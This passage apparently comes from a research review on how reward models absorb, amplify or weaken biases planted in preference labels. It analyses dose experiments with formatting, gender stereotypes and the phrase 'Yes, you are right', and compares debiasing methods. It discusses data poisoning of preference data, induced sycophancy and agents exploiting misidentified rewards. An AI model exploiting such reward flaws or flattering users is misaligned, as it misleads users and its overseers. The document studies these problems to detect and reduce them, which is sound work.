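Flipping causes a further problem, because no set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit the flipped labels exactly. Say M is a marked response, A is an unmarked one of the same quality, and B is an unmarked one that beats each of them 90% of the time before flipping. After 20% flipping, M beats A 60% of the time and B 28% of the time. Scores that fit both results put B 1.35 points above A, which implies that B beats A 79% of the time. But B still beats A 90% of the time, because neither has the marker and the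 experimenter did not flip labels between them, so the reward model can only approximate the three win rates.

The compromise can look like amplification. Suppose the marked response originally had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being preferred, in equal numbers of pairs, and a reward model keeps its original quality scores and can add only one fixed bonus for the marker. The bonus that minimises the loss is 0.70 points. On matched pairs, where the two responses are equally good, this gives the marked response a 67% chance of being preferred, although the labels favour it only 60% of the time. A more flexible network would reach a different compromise.

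In extreme cases, a poor fit can reverse the direction of the bias. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses for which the labels' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 points, yet the best-fitting scores are 0.07 points lower for the agreeing responses. They also show that if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of e in the fitted probabilities can lower the gap by at most e / 0.09. For a planted preference of 60%, an average error of four percentage points is enough that this bound no longer rules out a reversal.

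### Why a trained model misses the yardstick

Regularisation, which penalises large weights or scores to prevent overfitting, usually weakens a planted preference. In the simplest case, adding a penalty of 0.05b² to the average loss, where b is the bonus for the marker, lowers the bonus from 1.39 to 0.90 points for an 80% preference and from 0.41 to 0.29 for a 60% preference. The penalty may also weaken what the network has learned about quality, and may weaken it more than the preference for the marker if quality takes larger weights to represent. The marker's bonus would then be smaller but have more influence relative to quality.

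Stopping training early has a similar effect. Each training step changes the bonus in proportion to the remaining error in the probability, so the bonus changes more slowly as it nears its target. With a step size of 1 and a starting bonus of zero, a model learning an 80% preference reaches a bonus of 0.70 points after three steps and 1.21 after ten. Small datasets often mean few steps, so a weak bonus after a small dose may be due only to short training.

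Random label errors weaken a preference before training begins. If 10% of labels flip at random, an 80% preference becomes 74%, and the justified bonus falls from 1.39 to 1.05 points. Frankel and colleagues call an artificial labeller with such errors unbiased because the errors favour neither response. This is right about direction, but the errors still reduce the strength of the preference. A reward model that learns the 74% preference has copied its labels accurately but understates what the labellers wanted.

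Forced choices between equally good responses also make a preference look weaker. If labellers have no preference in half the pairs and pick at random, an 80% preference in the other half appears as 65% overall. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) tested the effect of ties on reward models, using artificial data with known true rewards. It gave tied pairs random labels and trained two copies of one network, one with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and one with a loss that allows for ties. On average, the ordinary model's score gaps were 0.02 to 0.04 points further from the true gaps than the other model's, and this difference grew as ties became more common.

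Overfitting has the opposite effect. When the marked response always wins, as in designs that add new pairs, p is 100% and the formula gives an infinite bonus. The loss keeps falling as the bonus grows, so more training always increases the bonus. With the same step size as before, it is about 2.3 points after ten steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. The apparent strength of the planted preference therefore depends on when training ended, and no finite bonus can count as amplification.

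Small doses can create this situation by chance. If labellers prefer the marker 90% of the time and only ten pairs contain it, there is about a one-in-three chance that all ten will favour it. A large network trained repeatedly on the same data can also memorise individual pairs. Since each pair usually has only one label, the network then predicts every preference with near certainty, and all its score gaps become too large, for quality as well as for the marker. Rescaling the gaps to fit held-out labels corrects much of this inflation.

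The remaining cause is a feature that stands in for quality the network can't measure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes, for example, how reward models trained on the Skywork data learn surface cues that do predict the chosen response. Suppose the marked response is correct in 75% of pairs, and labellers ignore the marker and pick the correct response 90% of the time. The marked response then wins 70% of the time. A network that has no ability to tell which response is correct does best by giving the marked response a bonus of 0.85 points. The best bonus falls to 0.71 points if the network can identify the correct response 80% of the time, to 0.36 at 95%, and to zero only if it never makes a mistake.

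Studies of image classifiers have found something similar. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites Wang and Russakovsky, who found that amplification depends partly on which of two correlated things is easier to recognise. It also cites Hall and colleagues, who found that amplification varies with model size, amount of data and training time, and that more data does not always reduce it.

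With a stand-in feature, whether the reward model has amplified a bias depends on how the bias is defined. If it means the labellers' preference for the marker itself, any bonus is amplification, because the labellers in the example had no such preference. If it means the 70% conditional rate, a bonus of 0.85 points copies the bias and a bonus of 0.36 points weakens it. Inserting the marker into responses at random before labelling avoids this ambiguity.

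## How little biased data does it take to shift a reward model?

A few hundred biased preference pairs can be enough to shift a reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that adding biased data that made up less than 1% of the total gave a reward model a clear preference for bold text or lists. How surprising this is depends on what the rest of the data contained.

### Adding up to a thousand formatted pairs

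The researchers started from UltraFeedback, which contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by different language models and scored by GPT-4. They paired responses whose scores differed by more than one point, which gave 71,600 pairs, and deleted every sample containing the format under study. To make the biased pairs, they had seven language models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena and kept responses that used bold text or lists. They then removed the formatting from a copy of each response and labelled the formatted original as preferred.

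They trained Llama-3-8B-it, a model with 8 billion parameters that already follows instructions, for one pass over the combined data. They tested it on 200 matched pairs per format, made in the same way as the added pairs. The bracketed ranges in the table are 95% intervals for a sample of 200, calculated from the reported win rates.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Number added to 71,600 | Matched-pair win rate, bold | Matched-pair win rate, lists |
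|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% (51–64) | 51.0% (44–58) |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% (54–68) | 71.5% (65–78) |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% (59–73) | 74.0% (68–80) |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% (83–93) | 77.5% (72–83) |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% (74–85) |

The numbers of pairs are calculated from the shares and are almost exactly round. It is unclear whether the researchers counted the 71,600 pairs before or after deleting the formatted ones. In another experiment, they deleted pairs with bold text or lists, which made up 57% of the data. If the same happened here, 500 added pairs would be about 1.6% of the data instead of 0.7%.

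The win rate rose with fewer biased pairs for lists than for bold text. The first 100 list pairs raised it by 20.5 points, and the next 900 added only 8. The first 100 bold pairs raised it by 3.5 points (seven of the 200 test pairs), and most of the increase came between 250 and 500 pairs.

The 100% ceiling on win rates doesn't explain why the list curve flattens early while the bold curve steepens late. If the bonus for a format follows a normal distribution across test pairs, the win rate can be converted to the average bonus divided by its standard deviation, which has no ceiling. On that scale, lists go from 0.03 to 0.57, 0.64, 0.76 and 0.82, and bold goes from 0.19 to 0.28, 0.41 and 1.17.

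With 200 test pairs, the smaller steps in either curve could be noise. The rise for lists from 71.5% to 74% to 77.5% is well within sampling error, and so is the first step for bold. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, and the table has only one run per dose.

In a combined run, the researchers added 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. They used more list pairs because they had noticed that the bold bias tended to dominate when the proportions were equal. The win rates were 83% for bold and 80% for lists, close to the 88% and 79.5% from the separate runs. This partly confirms the large effect of 500 bold pairs, and neither format clearly suppressed the other at these doses.

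The starting point for bold, 57.5%, is less certain. The paper treats it as a significant bias that remained after the researchers deleted all bold text. But another reward model they trained without formatted pairs preferred bold in only 49% of cases, so the higher figure may be partly due to chance.

### A large effect or a weak copy?

The effect is large given how little of the dataset was biased. Training took about 560 steps of 128 pairs each, so at the lowest dose fewer than one step in five included a biased pair, and the network saw each of those pairs once. This still moved the result for lists from no preference to 71.5%. Research on data poisoning, the deliberate tampering with training data, also finds effects from altering small shares of preference data. In *PoisonBench* (2024), the effects grew with the share.

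The reward model's bias towards each format was weaker than the bias in its labels. The researchers had deleted the natural examples of each format, so the only pairs that contained it were the added ones, which favoured it every time. The conditional rate was therefore 100% at every dose. A win rate usually says little about how faithfully a model copies its labels, but it does when the conditional rate is 100%, because a faithful copy would prefer the formatted response in all 200 test pairs. The reward model preferred the plain version in 45 of the 200 after training with 500 added list pairs, and in 24 after training with 500 added bold pairs.

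The paper doesn't report the score gaps, so how far the learned preference fell short is unknown. The gaps could be small. In the keyword experiment in *Alignment Tampering*, the reward model preferred the response with the keyword in 76.9% of pairs, close to the 77.5% for lists, with an average advantage of 0.61 points. For a typical pair, that corresponds to a choice probability of about 65%.

The planted preferences also look modest compared with the natural preference for formatting. When the researchers left the formatted pairs in UltraFeedback and added none of their own, the reward model preferred bold in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. The natural labels favoured lists much less consistently than the planted ones, but they were far more numerous and covered more varied contexts.

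The test could overstate the planted bias. The researchers made the training and test pairs by the same procedure, so the plain version was always an edited text. A list without its numbering can read awkwardly, and a reward model that had learned to penalise awkward edits would also score well on this test. Plain responses that a language model had written from scratch would help to separate this effect from a bias towards formatting, though they would differ from the formatted responses in other ways.

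### Why a feature without counterexamples is cheap to learn

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a formula that shows what the missing counterexamples do. They study DPO in a simple model where the score is a weighted sum of features and score gaps are small. With their scaling constant set to 1, the loss is the ordinary reward-model loss. For a feature whose differences are unrelated to differences in quality, the weight at the end of training is

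weight = 2 × (average difference) / (average squared difference)

where the difference is the feature's value in the chosen response minus its value in the rejected one. For a marker that is either present or absent, this is +1, −1 or 0. Suppose a fraction d of all pairs has the marker in exactly one response, and the marked response wins a fraction p of those. The average difference is then d(2p − 1) and the average squared difference is d, so

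bonus ≈ 2d(2p − 1) / d = 2(2p − 1)

The share of the data, d, cancels out, so in this model a marker that appears in 0.1% of pairs gets the same bonus as one that appears in half of them, provided the conditional rate is the same. For a 60% rate, the formula gives 0.40 points, close to the exact 0.41. The approximation is inaccurate when gaps are large, so for a 100% rate it gives 2 points, while the exact answer is infinite.

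The share of biased pairs does affect how fast the network learns the bonus. At the start of training, the push on the marker's weight is half the average difference, or d(2p − 1)/2. Doubling the number of biased pairs doubles this push but doesn't change where the weight eventually ends up. *From Lists to Emojis* therefore probably measured how much the bonus grew at each dose in one pass over the data, when more training would have let it grow without limit.

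In the simple model, only counterexamples can offset pairs that favor lists. A pair with no list in either response has no effect on the weight for lists, so 71,000 such pairs do not offset 100 that all favor lists. A real network shares its weights between features, so unrelated pairs can shift the score for lists a little, but there is no reason to expect them to lower it consistently.

The added pairs also make the bias easier to learn because the responses in each pair differ only in formatting, so only formatting can explain the label. Models also tend to learn simple features quickly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which is not about reward models, finds that a network's outputs settle much sooner for easy, irrelevant features than for the ones that matter. It also proves, for a simplified network, that this happens early in training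 if the irrelevant signal is strong enough.

A natural bias spread thinly across the data can take many examples to induce. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes sycophancy that emerged from DPO training on a dataset where nobody had planted it. Random samples needed at least 75,000 examples to produce as much sycophancy as the full dataset, and small samples did not induce it. The trained models were chatbots rather than reward models, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 100 list pairs, but it is a reason not to assume that a natural bias must also come from a handful of examples.

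### Going from 10% to 90%

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested much larger proportions of biased data. They planted nine patterns in data for maths problems, questions about a passage, and instructions such as a word limit. In one dataset, only the correct answers about a passage included an unnecessary date. For each pattern, they trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on two versions of the data, one with the pattern in 10% of examples and the other with it in 90%.

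None of their three training methods produces a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate the chosen answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses marked as good or bad and, like DPO, yields only an implicit score. The researchers measured how often the trained models answered correctly, but did not check whether the implicit score favoured the planted pattern. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, at 10% and then at 90%.

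| Planted pattern | DPO | KTO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct maths solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 55.1% → 56.7% |
| Correct answers about a passage contain a date | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 39.9% → 42.3% |
| The chosen answer about a passage is always "no answer" | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 46.5% → 10.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed for the planted words and dates. It fell sharply in the third case, where the pattern replaced the answer, at least for KTO and SFT. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that more spurious data does not always make a model worse. That is a fair reading of the accuracy figures, but a model can learn to add a date to every answer and still answer correctly, so the results don't show whether the models learned the planted preference.

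The 10% and 90% doses also differ mainly in how many pairs contain the planted pattern. At both doses, when a date is planted, the chosen answer has it and the rejected one doesn't. The researchers do not describe the remaining pairs as favouring answers without dates. Some may do so by accident, and words as common as "the" must appear in both answers of many pairs, but nobody controlled how often. Raising the dose therefore adds evidence for the pattern but leaves the amount of evidence against it uncontrolled.

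### Putting the counterexamples back

Ordinary preference data contains many pairs that oppose a planted bias. In a version of UltraFeedback with 61,135 pairs, *From Lists to Emojis* finds lists in 34.5% of preferred responses and 27.9% of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair use lists independently, about 15,200 pairs have a list only in the preferred response and about 11,200 only in the rejected one, so the response with the list wins 58% of these pairs. Adding 1,000 pairs in which the list wins would raise this rate to 59% and increase the log-odds by 0.06.

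Bold text is much rarer, at 3.2% and 2.6%. By the same estimate, adding 1,000 bold pairs would raise the conditional rate from 55% to 65% and the log-odds by 0.43. The same number of pairs would justify a shift seven times as large because there are about 1,600 opposing pairs instead of 11,200. If the opposing pairs are deleted, as in the experiment, the shift that the data would justify has no upper limit.

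One way to supply counterexamples is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in the irrelevant feature, and pick each winner at random. Suppose 500 pairs all favour lists. Adding 500 ties lowers the expected conditional rate to 75%, which corresponds to a bonus of 1.10 points. Adding 2,000 ties instead lowers the rate to 60% and the bonus to 0.41 points.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network that scored artificial data. Without ties, its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the irrelevant features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. The difference fell to about 45 points when ties made up a quarter of the training data, and kept shrinking as the share of ties grew. They also used DPO to train a language model to choose between hotels. When the irrelevant fields made better hotels look worse, adding ties raised the model's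 accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7%, without reducing its accuracy on data like the training set.

The effect of counterexamples depends on which ones are used as well as how many. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two responses equally, and that its effect grows with the gap between their scores. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with DPO on a similar hotel task and added 500 ties. Accuracy on the misleading test was 74.6% with randomly chosen ties and 92.1% with the ties where the model's score gap was largest.

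There is less evidence for text reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a 6.9% reduction in average miscalibration from fine-tuning on extra pairs in which the biased response loses. *From Constitutions to Control* comes closest to planting a bias against a known amount of opposing labels. It keeps each label against the gender stereotype with probability 1 − q. As q rose, a language model trained on responses picked by a standard neural reward model made many more stereotyped job recommendations. But the recommendations reflect both the reward model and the training that followed, so we can't tell from them how strong a preference the reward model had learned at each q.

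In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured score gaps directly but did not plant a feature. Wu randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and, at each level, trained one reward model built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma 2 (2 billion). The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved at about 16% swapped labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy changed far less. It fell by 0.9 points at 10% swapped labels, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% of the labels were swapped.

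Contradictory labels thus weaken a preference long before they reverse it. Accuracy and win rates depend only on which response scores higher, so a dose series with opposing pairs would miss much of their effect if it reported only win rates.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fitted Wu's swapped labels exactly would halve its gaps by the time 25% of labels had been swapped, or at about 15% for a preference that started at 95%. DeBERTa's result fits this range. Gemma's gaps shrank more slowly than an exact fit would predict, which hints that its preferences were resistant to contrary labels. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only three seeds and the uncertainty was about three points.

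Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Balanced labels also do not guarantee a neutral reward model. When half of all labels were swapped, so that they carried no information, the scores still correlated with length at 0.39.

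### What a mixed run would measure

A more informative version of the list experiment would keep 1,000 list pairs in the data and vary how many favour the list. Splits of 900 to 100, 750 to 250 and 600 to 400 justify bonuses of 2.20, 1.10 and 0.41 points. An even split justifies no bonus, so it would serve as a control. The researchers would run each split with several seeds and compare the average choice probability on matched pairs with the planted rate.

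Such a series could detect amplification, which the original could not, because no finite bonus exceeds what a 100% rate justifies. If the labels favoured lists 60% of the time and the reward model gave them an average choice probability of 75%, it would have amplified the bias. If the average were 52%, the model might have weakened the bias, or training might have ended too early. The latter is plausible because 1,000 pairs split 600 to 400 at first push the bonus upward only as hard as 200 unopposed pairs. A second series could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the 60% rate and increasing the number of pairs. If the choice probability rose toward 60% and stopped there, the earlier shortfall came from too little training on the feature.

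## Does the kind of reward model change how much planted bias gets through?

The experiments so far varied the labels. A developer who can't clean the labels, or doesn't know they are biased, could instead change the reward model. Three groups of researchers have planted a bias and compared how much of it reached different kinds of reward model. The amount differed by kind of model in all three experiments, largely because some models couldn't express the planted preference or could do so only with difficulty.

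### Flipping job choices toward a stereotype

*From Constitutions to Control* compares ordinary neural reward models with models that grade responses against a written list of criteria. Each prompt describes a person and two job openings, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. The researchers presented each of 200 cases once with a woman's name and once with a man's, which gave 400 preference pairs. A language model labelled each pair by choosing between two responses, one recommending each job. Exactly one response in each pair fits the stereotype, so the share of labels that favour stereotyped responses is also the conditional rate.

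They then flipped each label that went against the stereotype with probability q, varying q from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. A label they flipped at one value of q stayed flipped at every higher value, so the sets of flipped labels do not differ by chance from one value to the next.

The researchers took five neural reward models already trained on other preference data and trained them further on these pairs. Each reward model then picked the higher-scoring of two responses for 1,000 new cases, again with both names, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model on its 2,000 picks. They then counted how often the language model gave stereotyped recommendations in about 200 other cases. A model that ignored names would do so 50% of the time.

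With GPT-OSS 20B as the language model, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially with q when neural reward models had picked the responses, but changed little when the criteria-based models had. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B behaved similarly. The paper plots the shares as curves without giving numerical values, so the exact size of the rise is hard to state for any of the three language models.

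The bias also spread to films, which were not in the hiring data. The researchers paired films that men had rated higher than women did with films that women had rated higher than men did, and asked language models which one to suggest to a named friend. Models trained on the neural reward models' job choices increasingly matched the film to the friend's gender, so they had learned something broader than which jobs go with which names.

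These results show only indirectly what the reward models learned, because a model's picks, like win rates, don't show how strongly it prefers one response over another. The table shows what two hypothetical reward models would pick if each fitted the labels as well as it could. One can predict every original label, and the other can detect only whether a response fits the stereotype.

| Flip probability q | Labels that favour the stereotype | Stereotyped picks, model that predicts the original labels | Stereotyped picks, model that detects only the stereotype |
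|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52–58% | 52–58% | 100% |
| 20% | 62–66% | 52–58% | 100% |
| 40% | 71–75% | 52–58% | 100% |
| 60% | 81–83% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 90–92% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ranges reflect differences between the three language models that supplied the original labels. If an original label went against the stereotype, the model that predicts original labels gives the stereotyped response a probability of q, so it picks that response only when q exceeds 50%. A real reward model falls somewhere between these two. The paper concludes that neural reward models largely replicate the bias in the labels, but the curves show only that they pass it on.

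### Why the criteria left little room for the stereotype

The alternative is a rubric-based reward model. The researchers used a language model to turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. They kept 89 that mattered in their experiments. A language model grades each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

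reward = w₁ × grade₁ + w₂ × grade₂ + … + w₈₉ × grade₈₉

Fitting the model to preference labels sets the 89 weights and nothing else.

One criterion covers discrimination. To grade it, the language model gets a fresh answer to the same prompt without the name and other signs of gender, then measures how far the original response departs from that answer, regardless of who benefits. Suppose the fresh answer recommends electrician over dental hygienist. For Michael, the stereotyped response (electrician) matches that answer and gets a grade of 0, while the other response gets 3. For Ashley, the stereotyped response (hygienist) gets 3 and the other gets 0. Any weight on this criterion therefore pushes toward the stereotype for one name and away from it for the other. Even if every label favours the stereotype, the two effects cancel and the best weight is about zero.

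A stereotype could still get in through another criterion. If the grader tended to find stereotyped advice better suited to the user, the weight on that criterion would rise with q. The flat curves suggest that little bias got in this way. The researchers also fitted a version that ruled out negative weights for good behaviours and positive weights for bad ones. It gave much the same result as the unconstrained version, so the choice of criteria, rather than the constraint, seems to have limited the bias.

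A rubric model can learn the bias when its rubric does contain the relevant criterion. The same paper reports that a rubric model fitted to Gemma's preferences gave sycophancy a positive weight, although nobody had planted this bias and the constitution Gemma was following discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could see the bias in the weights and correct it, which would be much harder in a neural network.

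Differences in training data could also explain part of the rubric's stability in the hiring experiment. The rubric model was trained on 200 of the 400 hiring pairs, together with unaltered rankings from tasks about politics, harmful requests and feedback on writing. If each ranking of n responses counts as n − 1 choices, hiring supplied only about 200 of 3,200 choices. Because the tasks share weights, the unaltered rankings would have limited how far the flipped labels could shift those weights. The neural reward models had no unaltered rankings from other tasks to limit the effect of the flipped labels. Fitting the rubric to the hiring pairs alone would show how much this mattered.

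The other possibility is that the rubric provided little basis for choosing either job, since criteria about honesty and harm may not reveal whether someone would make a better electrician or dental hygienist. A reward model that chose between the two jobs almost arbitrarily would also produce a flat curve near 50%. The paper doesn't report how often the rubric models picked the more suitable job, which would show whether they resisted the bias or chose almost arbitrarily.

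### Planting the phrase "Yes, you are right"

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed how a neural reward model learns without changing its input. Their 1,727 training examples were questions in which the user suggests an answer and adds that they are unsure. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response with probability 80%, and otherwise at the start of the rejected one. The labels therefore favoured the phrase at a conditional rate of 80%, which justifies a bonus of 1.39 points.

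They describe this as sycophancy, but the user's suggestion was correct in every training prompt, so the phrase was true. The experiment planted a preference for a marker, not for agreeing with mistakes.

To remove the preference, Wang and colleagues aimed for a property called counterfactual invariance: a response should get the same score with the phrase as it would have had without it. Testing this directly requires matched pairs, which are hard to make for features such as length. They enforced a weaker condition, that scores should follow the same distribution in responses with the feature and responses without it:

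total loss = preference loss + λ × (distance between the two distributions of scores)

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when the distributions match, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a mismatch. A large bonus for the phrase separates the distributions and raises the total loss, so the trained model gives the phrase a smaller bonus than the labels justify. This reduction is deliberate, but it makes the model fit the labels less well.

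Wang and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty. The pooled version compares all responses that contain the phrase with all that don't. The within-label version compares them separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones. Suppose an ideal reward model scores correct answers two points higher than incorrect ones and gives no points for the phrase. Responses with the phrase are correct 80% of the time and average 1.6 points, while those without it average 0.4. The pooled penalty counts this gap as bias, although it comes entirely from correctness. To close the gap, the reward model must penalise the phrase or reward correct answers less. Among chosen responses, the average is two points with or without the phrase, so the ideal reward model incurs no within-label penalty.

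The researchers trained a language model with PPO against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. They reported the share of prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase. The last column of the table converts this share into a rate per response, assuming every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses had the phrase | Implied rate per response |
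|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% | 99.8% |
| Pooled penalty | 62.64% | 99.1% |
| Within-label penalty | 19.78% | 96.8% |

On this assumption, the fall from 93% to 20% means the phrase became only three percentage points rarer. If it instead appeared in every response to some prompts and in none to the others, the rate per response would have fallen to 20%. The published figures fit either extreme. The language model had also learned the phrase before PPO began, from chosen responses that usually contained it, so a reward model that neither rewarded nor penalized the phrase would have done little to remove it. The results show that the penalty weakened the planted preference, but not by how much.

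### Splitting the text into two sets of variables

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) planted the same phrase and measured the reward model directly. The user suggested a correct answer in some prompts and an incorrect one in others, and the preferred response was always correct. The researchers added the phrase to the preferred response with probability 80% when the user was right, and to the rejected response with probability 20% when the user was wrong. They added it only to responses that agreed with the user, so this design is closer to real sycophancy than the one it adapts.

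They then varied the first probability from 10% to 80% in the test data and set the second to 100% minus the first. At 80%, the phrase predicts the right answer as well as it did in training, while at 10% it mostly accompanies wrong answers. The accuracy at the worst setting shows how badly a reward model does when the phrase misleads it.

Their own method trains the reward model in two stages:

1. An encoder built on the language model BERT compresses each prompt and response into a small set of numbers, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the text from them. The numbers form two groups. One may vary with the phrase, and a penalty pushes the other to be statistically independent of it.
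2. A small network learns to score responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. It sees only the independent group.

If the split is perfect, the reward model cannot give the phrase a bonus at any dose, because the phrase does not change the model's input. Ng and colleagues prove that the independent group can be recovered if the unwanted feature affects the remaining variables strongly enough. Their second experiment used shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size.

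| Reward model | Worst-case accuracy, phrase | Worst-case accuracy, shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| With Wang and colleagues' penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Two groups of variables | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model did slightly worse than random on the phrase, so it relied on the phrase heavily, though not completely. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, half the pairs would contain the phrase. At the most misleading setting, a model that always followed the phrase would be right on only 10% of those pairs, and its overall accuracy would be below 0.40.

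Even a reward model trained without the phrase was not very accurate. Ng and colleagues' model stayed within 0.05 of that model's accuracy at every setting, so the model trained without the phrase reached at most about 0.68 where theirs reached 0.63. All the reward models in this comparison were small networks that worked from compressed text, so a shortcut could help them more. The 0.54 for Wang and colleagues' penalty also comes from such a network. Their own experiment used Llama-3-8B, so the comparison is little evidence of how the penalty would perform at that scale.

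A further test on the shoe reviews suggests that much of the improvement in accuracy came from the new compressed representation, and that separating the variables contributed less. When the reward model received both groups of variables, including the one that varies with the unwanted feature, its worst-case accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary model. Dropping the unwanted group raised it to 0.60. Dropping that group had a larger effect on the measured bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15 on a scale where zero means none.

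### Does a restricted model lose useful information?

A reward model that guesses at random has no bias, so low bias proves little without evidence that the model can still recognise good responses. Wang and colleagues' other experiments show this problem. They filtered three sets of reviews so that the positive ones all mentioned a particular subject, such as food, and trained language models to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy on reviews that mention a subject, then the size of the bias regardless of direction, both averaged over the three subjects tested in each dataset.

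| Reviews | Ordinary | Pooled penalty | Within-label penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, bias 13.9 | 97.7%, bias 3.8 | 98.6%, bias 0.6 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0%, bias 9.9 | 65.3%, bias 2.3 | 82.4%, bias 1.8 |
| IMDB films | 73.9%, bias 18.2 | 88.0%, bias 11.7 | 57.6%, bias 6.2 |

On Yelp, both penalties reduced the bias and greatly improved accuracy. On IMDB, the within-label penalty produced the lowest bias but lowered accuracy by 16 points, leaving it not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the reduction in bias may therefore come from guessing. Wang and colleagues leave the cause of this trade-off between bias and accuracy to future work.

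The loss occurs because a method that makes scores independent of a feature also suppresses anything correlated with that feature in the training data, which in the phrase experiments included correctness. Ng and colleagues' theory assumes that the variables worth keeping are independent of the unwanted feature, but planting the phrase mostly in correct answers breaks that assumption. In their shoe-review test, a reward model that received only the supposedly unwanted variables still reached a worst-case accuracy of 0.53, slightly better than random, which hints that those variables contained some information about sentiment.

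The evidence on how much information the rubric models lose is indirect. On harmful requests, rankings from the rubric models fitted for Gemma and Qwen matched those from neural reward models about as closely as the neural models' rankings matched each other. For GPT-OSS, the rank correlations with the neural models were only 0.35 to 0.45. The researchers point out that neural reward models have their own biases, so close agreement with them is not necessarily desirable. But correlations this low could also mean that the criteria or the grader missed things that matter.

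### Must someone name the bias in advance?

Wang and colleagues' penalty and the encoder that Ng and colleagues tested both need to know which responses contain the unwanted feature. That information is a large advantage in the phrase experiments, where anyone who had it could delete "Yes, you are right." from the training data before fitting an ordinary reward model. The methods are more useful for features that are easy to measure but hard to delete, such as length.

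Ng and colleagues also prove a result for unknown features. If several labellers each have their own preferences, the variables that influence all of them can be recovered under certain conditions, and a reward model could use only those. This would filter out one labeller's taste for bold text, but not a taste that every labeller shares, because the method can't distinguish a shared bias from a shared value. The paper's experiments do not test this method.

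The researchers wrote the rubric's criteria from a general document, so nobody had to name the planted bias. But the rubric blocked the stereotype only because no criterion recorded which gender benefited. A criterion for whether advice follows traditional roles would have let the reward model learn the stereotype from the flipped labels. A rubric protects against biases that its criteria don't capture, so a long list designed to cover most behaviours protects against fewer of them.

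In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti reduce spurious preferences by collecting better labels. They use active learning, in which the reward model's uncertainty helps determine which comparisons to ask about next. They also use transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Unlike an invariance penalty, which uses only existing labels, this approach gathers new evidence about what people want.

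### Do larger reward models pick up more bias?

Concern about model size predates the experiments on chatbots. In a 2022 workshop paper, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on preferences between recorded attempts at three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They found that the learned rewards were highly sensitive to spurious features and to increases in the reward model's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent.

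A fuller version of the study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), attributes reward misidentification to irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the state of the task. Its summary no longer lists capacity as a cause. The learned rewards made few errors on held-out comparisons but failed in unfamiliar states. Agents that optimised these rewards moved into those states, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

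The later experiments on text suggest that which features a reward model can use matters more than how many. A model with a single weight, on whether a response contains "Yes, you are right.", has almost no capacity but would learn the planted preference perfectly, while the rubric model has 89 weights and barely learned the gender stereotype. If a network already detects the phrase, adding capacity would not change the 1.39-point bonus implied by the labels.

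A larger reward model could even be less biased towards a feature that is a proxy for quality, like the marker that accompanied correct answers in the earlier example. It may recognise quality better and so rely less on a proxy such as length, but still learn a preference that the labels really contain just as readily.

The hiring experiment comes close to testing whether model size matters. Three of its neural reward models, all from the Skywork family, have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a fourth, from another family, has 27 billion. The researchers report that neural reward models in general passed on the planted stereotype, but they do not analyse the effect of size and did only one training run per setting. The Skywork models also differ in base model as well as size, since the largest builds on Llama 3.1 and the other two on Llama 3.2.

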